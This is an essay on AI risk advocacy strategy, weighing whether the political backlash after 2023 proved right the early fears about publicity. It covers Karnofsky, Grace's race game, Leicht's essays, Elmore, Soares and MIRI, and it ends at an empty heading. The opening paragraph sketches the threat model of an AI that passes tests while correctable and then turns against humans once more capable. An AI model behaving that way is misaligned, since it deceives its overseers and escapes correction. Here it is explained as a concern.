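# Did the backlash against AI risk advocacy vindicate the early caution about publicity?

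## What early AI risk thinkers feared from publicity, and how the issue became public

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade researchers, companies, governments and the public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Advocates mainly worry that people will lose control of it. Developers train a modern AI system by trial and error on a vast scale until it performs well, rather than writing out its goals by hand, so it could end up with goals they never intended. It could pass every test while people were still able to correct it, then act against them once it became more capable than they were, leading in the worst case to human extinction.

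Until 2023, few people spent much time on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By its own account, the institute first aimed to bring about such AI as quickly as possible, and turned to the danger around 2003 (MIRI 2024). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known case for concern in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began speaking about the risks at about the same time. Much of the field's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their donations and careers.

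Many early AI risk thinkers thought it unwise to take the matter to the public. They preferred to work quietly by doing research, advising officials and persuading companies. They distrusted public campaigning, which uses open letters, books, protests, advertising and electoral spending to influence voters and, through them, politicians. AI risk became prominent in 2023 anyway, and a backlash followed. Whether the backlash proves the cautious right depends on what would have happened if the advocates had stayed quiet.

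### Quiet work before 2023

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on large-scale risks from technology, brought many of the field's leading figures to San Juan for a long weekend. The group photograph in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows the three founders of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky. The organizers admitted no journalists, and nobody could pass on another person's talk without permission. In one session, participants considered whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction. The public results were a list of research priorities and an open letter.

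By the end of that year, Musk and Sutskever had helped found OpenAI, which became DeepMind's main rival. The conference may not have caused this, but private conversation among insiders clearly could not be relied on to prevent a race.

Some people did warn about AI publicly during this period. Stephen Hawking, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark published a warning in April 2014, and Musk compared AI development to summoning a demon that October. The early caution was partly a reaction to media coverage of such remarks.

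People worried about AI risk cooperated extensively with the companies developing AI. Scott Alexander, in an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), asked listeners to imagine oil firms and environmental activists as a single "fossil fuel community" that went to the same parties. Two of the biggest AI safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing the technology. Safety advocates who campaigned against those companies would have been opposing their friends and, in some cases, their employers.

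### Six predictions

The early caution about publicity combines several causal claims from different writers, and any of them could be right even if the others were wrong.

1. Publicity would start or speed up a race, because people who learned that AI was powerful would try to build it first.
2. It would make the subject look cranky, so that serious researchers and officials kept their distance.
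3. It would provoke AI researchers and companies into organized opposition, or counter-mobilization.
4. It would tie the issue to one party, so that people accepted or rejected it out of party loyalty (partisan coding).
5. It would produce crude rules, written too early by people who did not understand the technology.
6. It would be hard to undo: advocates could go public later, but could not go quiet again.

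Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), linked several of these fears in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in May 2016. Publicizing the risk could lead to distorted press coverage, and Karnofsky believed that to some degree it already had. Such coverage would make premature regulation more likely, and researchers who opposed that regulation might then turn hostile to any discussion of the risk. Karnofsky thought that rules made in 2016 would probably do harm, by slowing useful systems that posed little danger or by driving research abroad.

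The same document gives some evidence against the fear that researchers would be hostile. Open Philanthropy had asked 35 people in AI and machine learning for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 of these conversations had taken place. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. This evidence is weak because a few prominent researchers whom staff suspected of deep scepticism declined to talk, and because a private conversation with a funder is less likely to provoke hostility than a public campaign.

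The careers organization 80,000 Hours made the point about reputation in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide first published in 2018 and since revised. It described AI policy and strategy as perhaps the riskiest field it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and the work involves coordinating groups whose interests conflict. It also warned that first impressions last because journalists draw on earlier coverage. As an example, it cited its own early search for easy publicity for the idea of taking a well-paid job to give the money away. Years of corrections did not end the association.

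*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert 2017) is the fullest treatment of irreversibility, and concerns effective altruism as a whole. Schubert defined a move as less reversible the more effort or money it directly takes to undo. A movement can become political much more easily than it can become apolitical again, so becoming political removes options it may later want, such as recruiting from both parties. Leaders who are unsure but expect to learn more therefore have reason to wait.

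The second half of Schubert's argument is less favorable to caution. If the chance that a movement takes the irreversible step is at least *p* every year, the chance that it has not done so after *n* years is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5 percent a year, that leaves about a one in five chance of holding out for thirty years. Publicity is also a step that one person can take for everybody. 80,000 Hours describes the general problem, known as the unilateralist's curse: if ten people each judge a risky project separately, and any of them can launch it, the most optimistic person decides. For both reasons, supporters of silence could never count on maintaining it.

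*Preventing AI safety politicization*, a later post, stated the fear of party politics most bluntly. When it was written, vocal movements already existed on each side, but the major US parties had no clear positions. Politicization is the process by which more and more political actors notice an issue and fight over it. In the post's worst case, one party turns completely against safety measures, which would leave little hope of averting the danger in the long run.

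### How a warning could start a race

In January 2023 Karnofsky gave the clearest explanation of how publicity could lead to the predicted race. He imagined someone trying to get a friend to care about AI risk. The speaker has to argue that AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes, and that building it hastily could endanger everyone, including its builders. The speaker starts with AI's power, because the friend won't care about the danger without first accepting that claim. It is also much easier to grasp. The friend accepts it, never quite absorbs the danger, and concludes that the right people or the right country must build powerful AI first.

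Karnofsky used the term "competition frame" for the view that what matters most about powerful AI is who builds it first. The opposite view, the "caution frame", is that a rushed race could leave every contestant worse off. Even the word "dangerous" can push listeners towards the competition frame, because dangerous things are usually powerful. Karnofsky also expected trouble from people who had only a vague idea of the danger. When early systems seemed to behave well, these people might decide that the problem had gone away and call for AI to be developed as fast as possible.

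Karnofsky reported having seen this happen in several significant cases but gave no examples, so outsiders cannot check. The argument is most persuasive about governments, because staying ahead of other countries is already part of their job. In February 2023, in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky admitted being nervous about most ways governments might get involved at that point. Karnofsky thought they were too inclined to see AI as a competition and were "stickier" than companies, meaning that they found it harder to drop rules that no longer made sense. Karnofsky advised them to avoid premature action, hire people with expertise, fund safety research and gather intelligence on other countries' progress.

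Despite these concerns, Karnofsky recommended explaining the danger in detail to people who would keep listening, and avoiding slogans. Karnofsky had followed a version of this rule with an earlier series of essays on AI, accepting podcast invitations but not seeking them. In the January piece, Karnofsky acknowledged that one could argue raising awareness had so far done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI, but disagreed because almost nobody would have been working on the problem without those efforts.

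### The reasons against slowing AI down

A month before Karnofsky's story, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had criticized the reluctance in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace (2022) described something close to a taboo, in which people who thought AI might kill everyone would spend a decade on technical solutions yet dismiss the idea of slowing the technology. She had heard that if safety advocates slowed American companies, less careful people elsewhere would win, and that only the most conscientious laboratories would listen, leaving the field to the reckless. She had also heard that there was no hope of coordinating worldwide or convincing professors, let alone the public, that regulators were too ignorant to write good rules, and that agitation would betray friends in the industry. Grace quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected AI researchers to come to see safety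 advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". According to Grace, Yudkowsky had worried that spreading fear would alienate the top laboratories.

Her reply to the argument about a race used a simple game. Two sides each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. With no further danger, building is always the better choice, and that is an arms race. Now add a 50 percent chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs both sides 10. One side's average result becomes:

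| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The best move is now to copy the other side. If both hold back, neither gains by starting to build. If we keep Grace's other numbers and vary only the chance of disaster, each side should build below 45 percent and hold back above 90 percent, whatever the other does. Between those figures, it should copy the other side. Grace stressed that the numbers are made up, and real governments do not calculate like this. But the game shows where Karnofsky's friend went wrong. A listener who hears only about the prize will race, while one who comes to believe that disaster is likely has reason to stop. Publicity could therefore encourage either racing or restraint, depending on which belief it spreads.

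Grace answered the other objections more briefly. She argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, citing nuclear power and human cloning among her examples. Ignorant regulators make it hard to steer a technology precisely, but they routinely slow technologies down by accident. Grace had rarely had trouble discussing the risk with strangers, from Uber drivers to a makeup artist, and suspected that the sceptics who could not be persuaded were concentrated among intellectuals. Her evidence was anecdotal, and discussing the risk with a driver is much easier than withstanding a lobbying campaign. She leaned towards thinking that some efforts to slow AI were a good idea, and mainly wanted people to consider them.

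### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

By then the quiet period was nearly over, in large part because OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, millions of people had used a capable AI system for themselves. The salience of AI (how much attention the public and politicians give it) was rising before any of the major warnings of 2023 appeared. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

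On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the closed meeting in Puerto Rico, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they would not pause.

Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. In a *TIME* magazine article on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce new models, under an international agreement with real enforcement. According to MIRI, the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

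At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped create modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He attached no particular policy demand to his departure. It mattered because critics could dismiss a philosopher or an outsider more easily than a founder of the field.

The last of these warnings came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They asked for no specific law, but the people building the technology were now backing the extinction framing, which presents AI risk chiefly as a threat to humanity's survival.

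MIRI had mostly done research and addressed technical audiences, but in the same year it put policy and communications first. It said it did so because it had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time, and because the public and politicians had been more receptive than it expected. At a Senate forum that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present how likely they thought a doomsday outcome was. MIRI was judging the reception of its own message, and politicians can listen politely without intending to act. Even so, this was not the ridicule that the more cautious thinkers had predicted. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new strategy, arguing that technical evidence aimed at government advisers and company decision-makers would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

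### The costs that followed

- **2023:** "Doomer" spreads as a mostly hostile label for people who warn of catastrophe, while accelerationists, who want AI built faster and with few restraints, gather online under the name "e/acc".
- **From mid-2023:** Critics accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models.
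- **2025:** The United States and other governments shift their emphasis from safety to competitiveness.
- **2026:** AI becomes a cause for super PACs, US committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, and politicians divide more openly over regulation.

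## The view that the backlash proves the caution right

Several of these setbacks resemble what advocates of caution had predicted, and some people conclude that going public was a mistake. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has made the most detailed case against public campaigning in a series of essays since late 2024. Like the campaigners, Leicht takes catastrophic risks seriously and wants governments to act on them.

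### Warnings that came too early

In 2023, while the warnings were making headlines, one supporter worried that they had succeeded too soon. The public was hearing that extinction might be only years away, but the supporter thought AI capable of causing it was probably more than a decade off. The supporter expected that by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would look silly and be harder to persuade again just as the real danger approached. The supporter also suspected that most AI researchers still didn't consider the risk serious and imminent, despite the famous names on the public warnings, and might push back.

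The supporter, who did not call the publicity wrong, advised admitting openly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive and working with researchers who studied AI's present harms.

A backlash did come, but hardly for the reason forecast. The forecast assumed slow progress and a public that had stopped worrying. AI has advanced quickly, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 only about a year after the warnings, too soon for people to have tired of waiting. Some readers replied in 2023 that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the advocates had cried wolf, and so far they look right. The forecast would look better if politicians had abandoned the issue because no disaster had happened.

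### How private persuasion stopped working

Leicht's account of what went wrong starts with the quiet work of 2023. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025), Leicht argued that the methods used then were obsolete. Respected experts had met leaders who knew they needed help understanding AI, and had explained the technology and its dangers together. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had several such meetings, founded a government AI safety institute and hosted an international summit on AI safety.

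By 2025 politicians thought they already understood AI. Experts no longer seemed neutral either, since an aide could find their position on SB 1047 with one search. Republicans associated safety with the Biden administration. Leicht called safety policy "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", yet Democrats did not care enough to campaign on it. Voters told pollsters that they supported safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Congress sometimes passes bills quietly with votes from both parties, but only if neither party loses much politically by supporting them, which was no longer true of safety rules.

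Part of this supports the caution, because experts later lost access over reputations they had gained in a public fight over one bill. But private persuasion was the method that had stopped working, and Leicht even traced the lack of committed public support partly to the early decision to be an elite movement. AI risk advocacy might have become associated with Democrats even without a public campaign. Advocates took technical proposals to the people in office, who happened to be Democrats, and Republicans had a reason to object once the Biden administration adopted some of them. Leicht's diagnosis would be wrong if private briefings were still changing policy in the major capitals as they had in 2023.

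### Why a mass movement is hard to steer

Some advocates drew the opposite lesson, that if politicians would not listen to experts, voters would have to make them listen. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, were about to publish a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, a protest group, had won national headlines in Britain with a campaign against Google DeepMind. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, had begun to steer people into movement-building. Leicht replied in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that these efforts would probably do more harm than good.

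The argument starts from the claim that members of a movement commit to specific demands and often treat a change of demand as betrayal, while useful demands about AI have to change as the technology does. Leicht thought that a movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a limit of 10²⁵ calculations for training a model, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Leicht cited the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a successful movement that united very different people behind a single aim but could not have moved them to another issue. The example is doubtful, because much of that coalition later regrouped behind Nigel Farage's party Reform UK. Movements may be more adaptable than Leicht supposed, although a movement whose demands keep growing is no easier to steer.

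Campaigners also need to know whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still track their progress. Nobody can measure a fall in the chance of extinction. Some apparent victories may even do harm, as when a company stops releasing its best model but keeps using it internally.

Leicht expected many people to join the movement for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, worry about the environment or dislike of big technology companies. Leicht thought politicians could satisfy these people with rules that did little to prevent catastrophe. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* described how little cohesion there was among striking Hollywood writers, communities protesting against a data center and researchers writing about superhuman AI.

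*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, an international study, tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action. They also reduced support for extreme petitions, which is some evidence against the fear that politicizing AI must polarize people. But the messages were about economics, and people may react differently to talk of extinction.

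A movement could also weaken the influence advocates already had. If expert groups and protesters share funders, opponents can blame the experts for anything the protesters do. According to Leicht, senior Trump administration officials were already watching where AI safety money went, and readily dismissed advice from groups with ties to the main funders. Research on other causes suggests that radicals can help moderates by making them look reasonable, which scholars call the radical flank effect. This works only if people see the two groups as clearly separate, and shared funding makes that unlikely.

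Public support is also less persuasive if it looks manufactured. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht gave populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon much of the credit, because senators believed their opposition was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous year organizing those conservatives, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the protests as the work of outside funders.

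This was a forecast about a movement that barely existed. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, and governments had already shifted their focus to competitiveness, so a mass movement cannot have caused either. The forecast would be wrong if a large movement kept to its original aim and won rules against catastrophic risk while officials continued to listen to expert groups.

### What happened to the demand for a pause

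In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both of the Democratic left, introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centers. The populist Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with their concerns, but moderate Democrats attacked the bill within hours, calling it "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, concluded that this radical flank had no friendly moderates to help, and that condemning the bill would become an easy way for other politicians to show that they weren't against technology.

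Leicht also thought that a partial success would be worse than failure. Advocates of a pause want an international treaty, which would take much longer to negotiate than an American election season lasts. Politicians would probably pass a domestic pause and put off the treaty. Computing power, money and talent would then move to other countries, possibly beyond the reach of any democracy.

Much of this depends on Leicht's belief that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, with several private companies in the lead and democracies controlling most of the supply chain. A reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, pointed out that Leicht implicitly treats a pause as a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures, even though the people who design a pause would have some influence over what came after it.

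The bill is good evidence that a campaign about extinction had drifted into a fight over data centers, but weaker evidence that the campaign caused the trouble. A month later, Leicht acknowledged in *Seductive Salience* that this wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, because it already saw unrestrained corporations as a threat. Safety advocates had introduced its leaders to the subject earlier and supplied some of the language.

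### Rules that need precision

*Seductive Salience* also comes closest of these essays to the original caution. Leicht argued that once an AI issue becomes highly salient, policy on it follows the public's general mood rather than the merits. If unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI. Campaigning therefore widens the range of possible results, both good and bad.

That matters less when the aim is to block something. The groups that defeated the moratorium on state laws agreed on very little, but they only had to agree to oppose it. Leicht believes rules for the most advanced models are different, because a crude version could do more harm than no rules. Leicht would keep such rules, and any international treaty, away from public attention for as long as possible.

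This means delaying the public's say, which Leicht admitted was troubling. Leicht's defense was that elected representatives may try to find a solution first and let voters judge the result, with the next presidential election as a rough deadline. Leicht also conceded that advocates would be rational to go to the public if AI companies refuse every compromise. The case for avoiding publicity therefore depends on the companies' willingness to compromise, and it would fail if they used the lack of public attention to block every serious rule.

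Leicht soon found an example in a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed in June 2026. The bill would turn the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, and in return the industry would get preemption of many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected the deal, and one ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to school shootings. In *The Flood*, Leicht explained that the coalition from the moratorium fight included unions and child safety groups, most of which would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety. This is the best evidence for the claim that a broad coalition is hard to steer. It doesn't show that the coalition killed a good law, because Leicht thought the bill would probably have failed anyway.

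Campaign spending raised a similar problem. In a Democratic primary for a New York House seat, one super PAC network spent heavily for Alex Bores, the author of a state AI safety law, and the accelerationist super PAC Leading the Future spent heavily against him. Bores lost. Leicht thought that prominent spending generally attracts counterspending and scares other candidates away from AI altogether. But in *Failing the Future*, Leicht had already judged in April that Leading the Future was less effective than expected and that singling out Bores was a misstep.

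By that summer Leicht had moved some distance from telling funders to stay away from movement-building, because employees of AI companies were about to become rich and would spend money on politics whatever anyone advised. Leicht now wanted many separate organizations, each able to speak to a different political camp, so that opponents could not attack AI safety as a single cause. In Leicht's view, even donors who favored a pause should fund groups that called for one. Leicht also expected safety to become a mainstream concern as AI grew more capable.

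The November 2026 elections fit Leicht's account of salience fairly well. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judged that AI had decided few votes but that the results had made strong AI legislation much more likely. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) found AI's influence on the congressional results unclear. Leicht had expected momentum for regulation, so the important question now is whether the new laws address catastrophe or something else.

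### The valley of partial awareness

Another argument for caution concerns governments and builds on Karnofsky's point that people grasp AI's power before its danger. Suppose a government gradually becomes more aware of what AI could do.

- **Low awareness:** Officials treat AI as an ordinary technology. Worries about jobs or children can still lead to rules that slow it down.
- **Moderate awareness:** Officials realize that AI far beyond human ability could give one country a decisive advantage. They see China as the threat, and national security overrides the other worries.
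- **High awareness:** Officials understand that the AI itself could destroy them, and have a reason to stop.

Supporters of the argument call the middle range of awareness a valley because safety dips there before rising to its highest point. Grace's game follows the same pattern if we add a case where the prize is smaller than the cost of building, so neither side builds.

If this is right, publicity that brings a government only halfway to understanding the danger is worse than silence. Supporters can point to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) acknowledged the risk of catastrophe and still urged the United States to race. They also cite the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed although governments acknowledged the danger of nuclear weapons. But both examples also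 complicate the argument, because Aschenbrenner and the governments of 1946 knew about the danger and favored competition anyway. Fully understanding the danger may therefore not make governments as cautious as supporters hope.

The argument would be wrong if governments became more careful as soon as they learned of AI's power, or if they fully accepted the danger and raced anyway. It is hard to test because "awareness" combines several beliefs, and a supporter can always say afterwards that a government that raced must have been in the valley, aware of AI's power but not fully convinced of its danger. One supporter judged in 2025 that Washington had not yet reached the valley, because officials were talking about general technological competition rather than a struggle for survival. If so, the turn in 2025 does not confirm the argument.

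The valley can also be a reason to seek more attention, if advocates think they can get a government all the way across. The same supporter wanted skilled media work, so that after a serious accident people would blame the AI instead of terrorists or China.

### How much publicity to regret

The strictest version of the view is that all publicity was a mistake. This assumes that governments would have stayed largely unaware of AI's power if advocates had kept quiet, which is hard to believe given the release of ChatGPT. Even Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, described advocates as using a political opening that appeared when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

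Leicht's objection in 2025 was narrower. Leicht opposed deliberately building a mass movement but valued public support that arose by itself. Leicht also praised Encode, a youth advocacy group that had worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Small groups with one clear concern are harder for other causes to capture, and their mistakes do less damage to safety experts.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 post, expresses even less regret about publicity. It warns that people are starting to see AI safety as left-wing, and recommends silence about other political causes. Advocates could follow this advice and still campaign on AI as loudly as they like.

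## The view that the backlash was unavoidable or worth its price

People who defend the publicity make two arguments. Some think AI would have become a political fight even if AI risk advocates had kept quiet, because so much money, so many jobs and so much military power depend on it. Others accept that publicity provoked opposition but think the new laws, allies and attention from officials outweighed the harm.

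Many people believe both that the backlash was unavoidable and that the gains from publicity justified it, but these claims weaken each other. If AI's economic importance would have made it a political issue without the publicity, it would probably have made the public worry about AI too. Some of the credit for the gains would then belong to economics rather than to the publicity.

### Why AI might have become political anyway

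Even Leicht has done a lot to support the claim that a fight was coming. *AI Policy & Labor Politics* traced a line from the power loom, through the Luddite revolts of the early nineteenth century, to the trade unions and Britain's Labour party. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, from August 2026, Leicht discussed with ChinaTalk why even a little unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics.

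American voters also feel more negative than positive about AI, by 46 percent to 26 percent, according to *The Coming AI Backlash* from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects ranging from disclosure to bans on new data centers. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) reports that AI grew in importance to US voters more than any other issue in 2025. This rise came two years after the main warnings about extinction, which suggests that something besides the warnings caused it.

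If this argument is right, people should also be fighting over AI on issues where AI risk advocates have done little, such as wages, electricity and children's use of chatbots, and these fights should grow as AI affects more of daily life. The argument would look wrong if hostility had appeared mainly where and when advocates campaigned.

But this argument is about AI in general, and the early caution was about catastrophic risk. Politicians fight over airlines' fares and labor disputes but mostly leave aviation safety to specialists. Catastrophic risk might have been left to specialists too, even while the country argued furiously about jobs. *AI Politics Polarization and Chaos* is more pessimistic and compares AI safety with pandemic safety just before COVID-19. It predicts that both sides will attack safety researchers, one as servants of the capitalists and the other as Luddites or Chinese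 agents.

### Elmore's case for going public

In 2023 Holly Elmore, who founded the nonprofit Pause AI US at about that time, made the fullest early case for public advocacy. She had come from animal advocacy, where some groups negotiate with companies while others attack them. When the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a clean meat startup, the Good Food Institute could celebrate while the Humane League campaigned against Tyson on social media. Elmore thought that AI safety had only negotiators, and that the field had avoided outside pressure because its subject used to sound absurd, which was no longer true after ChatGPT.

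Elmore expected public support to give the negotiators something to bargain with. An outside group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities depended on the companies for access, but she suggested that if the public were angry enough, the companies might beg for the tests. She also expected public support to make it easier for politicians to resist industry lobbyists. In a YouGov poll taken just after the open letter of March 2023, 58 to 61 percent of US adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, and a replication found 51 percent. These figures show only that people will support a pause when asked, which takes much less commitment than voting on the issue.

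Elmore also applied Schubert's point about irreversibility to waiting, arguing in effect that it loses options too. If advocates stayed silent, the public would learn about AI from companies and from politicians with their own purposes. By the time advocates changed their minds, the issue might already be partisan and people might depend on AI too much to accept a pause.

She considered politicization the biggest danger of her approach. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to pause AI, and his opponents would start to identify with the accelerationists overnight. She saw little that anyone could do to prevent this, beyond building a coalition too diverse to pigeonhole. She wrote that AI would become politicized "whether we get involved in it or not".

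### The reply that politicization is a matter of degree

One reader objected that this was too quick. Politicization probably varies in intensity, the reader argued, and it can take "thousands of different shapes", some of which still let officials discuss catastrophic risk sensibly. Even if advocates could not prevent it, they could make it milder. The reader also thought there was a lot to protect. Members of Congress from both parties were making sensible proposals, the president of the European Commission had told the European Parliament that AI might threaten humanity's survival, and Britain was preparing its summit. The reader asked whether Microsoft executives would still have signed the extinction statement if protests for a pause had begun six months earlier.

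Another reader pointed out that public advocacy need not be hostile, citing Martin Luther King, and that a movement can go from considerate to confrontational more easily than it can go back. Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and said she would be relieved if they kept working. She ruled out violence but thought hostility sometimes works where nothing else does, and she wanted people to stop treating the AI companies' work as a normal, legitimate business. One of her critics was more worried after the exchange than before it.

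The critics have the stronger argument. The fact that AI would become political anyway does not show how much campaigning adds. Elmore's conclusion would follow only if the other causes were so strong that campaigning made no further difference, and she did not show that.

Other issues suggest that the degree of politicization varies. *Preventing AI safety politicization* cites the ozone layer and aviation safety as subjects that largely escaped party conflict. For ozone, the evidence of harm was clear and immediate, and industry helped design the solution. Gun control became more partisan after 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, but supporters of both parties still want to keep guns from people under restraining orders for domestic violence.

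Climate change is a harder case. Campaigners appealed to everybody's interest in a livable planet, but the subject still became left-wing, which *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* blames on decades of effort by the fossil fuel industry. AI companies have at least as much to lose from strict rules as fossil fuel companies do, so ozone may be too hopeful a comparison. But climate change is much less partisan in many other countries than in the United States, even though the threat is the same.

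None of this justifies silence, because quiet work can politicize an issue too, as it did when advocates took their proposals to the Biden administration. In 2025, a policy advocate who had lobbied Congress argued that the mistake had been to push for an executive order with only one party's support, and recommended endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. The advocate also reported that Republican staff were still not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. The number of parties involved seems to have mattered more here than the amount of publicity.

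The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement only two months after the open letter, so public demands for a pause clearly didn't make cooperation impossible. A crowd outside Microsoft's office might have put companies off more than a letter did.

In the *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023), Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, was willing to accept that a pause would be better than no pause but was not convinced that *advocating* one would make the world better. Politics gives so little feedback that it is hard to know even whether advocacy helps or hurts. Miles also shared Karnofsky's worry that warnings advertise AI's power. Miles did attend a protest in San Francisco, as did Elmore, and carried a sign saying "Careful Now".

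Elmore answered that people take more from a slogan than its literal content. They hear "Pause AI" and conclude that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option. This is plausible, and it means advocates can campaign honestly while unsure of a policy's details. But it doesn't settle Miles's question, because a government might still take the slogan as a reason to race.

### Soares's case for speaking plainly

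By 2025 some advocates thought they had evidence that the gains were real. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argued that officials respond better to people who plainly state the danger they believe in than to people who substitute a milder one. Listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief or proposes a remedy that doesn't match the threat. If advocates say that AI may kill everyone but ask for annual reports, an official may reasonably suspect that they want something else, such as rules that protect the big companies.

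Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests, though encouraged to speak their minds, went no further than suggesting that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe humanity out, possibly starting within three years. The story shows that the guests had misjudged their audience. It is weaker evidence that plain speech persuades people, because the official already believed in the danger.

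The reception of Soares and Yudkowsky's book before publication is better evidence. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also reported less flattering results. Few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but at that point none would do so in public, which suggests they still expected that agreeing would hurt them politically.

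Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules with real force. One drafter concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, but acknowledged that the evidence didn't favor either view. The drafter later found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that the success of plain speech in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. This matters a great deal because the early caution was advice for 2023 and before.

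Soares used "courage" to mean naming the real concern, which a speaker can do politely. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares approved of saying "I'm not talking about a tiny risk", but disapproved when someone who fears superintelligence says only that terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons. One critic agreed that people should state their concerns plainly but found it annoying when they treated a contested claim as obvious. Another, who thought the book's title was false, said that people with less extreme views should state them just as confidently. So the advice doesn't require people to use the extinction framing if they don't believe it.

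If the argument is right, officials who hear blunt warnings will do more than those who hear soft ones, and private agreement will gradually become public. It would be wrong if blunt advocates kept getting private praise while softer advocates got laws passed.

### Why MIRI accepted the loss of access

MIRI had already committed itself to this approach when it put policy and communications ahead of research, which it had begun to scale back in late 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. It then published a communications strategy to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide (MIRI, 2024).

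Several people had advised MIRI's communications team to be more diplomatic. It declined, partly because many other groups were already offering a message that their own staff privately thought too weak. It also thought that ordinary bargaining would reduce any law to a useless compromise, and that officials would pass strong enough laws only if they really believed that their own children would die. MIRI expected that officials might discount its views or stop inviting it in the short term. It left protests to others but hoped that pressure from voters would help.

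Much of the disagreement with Leicht is about what each side wants from government. Leicht wants precise rules, which take trusted experts and patient negotiation, so the backlash can do serious harm by reducing advocates' access to government. MIRI thinks nothing short of a worldwide halt is enough, so by its standard advocates lose little if they are shut out of negotiations over a modest bill.

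### The argument that political will is the bottleneck

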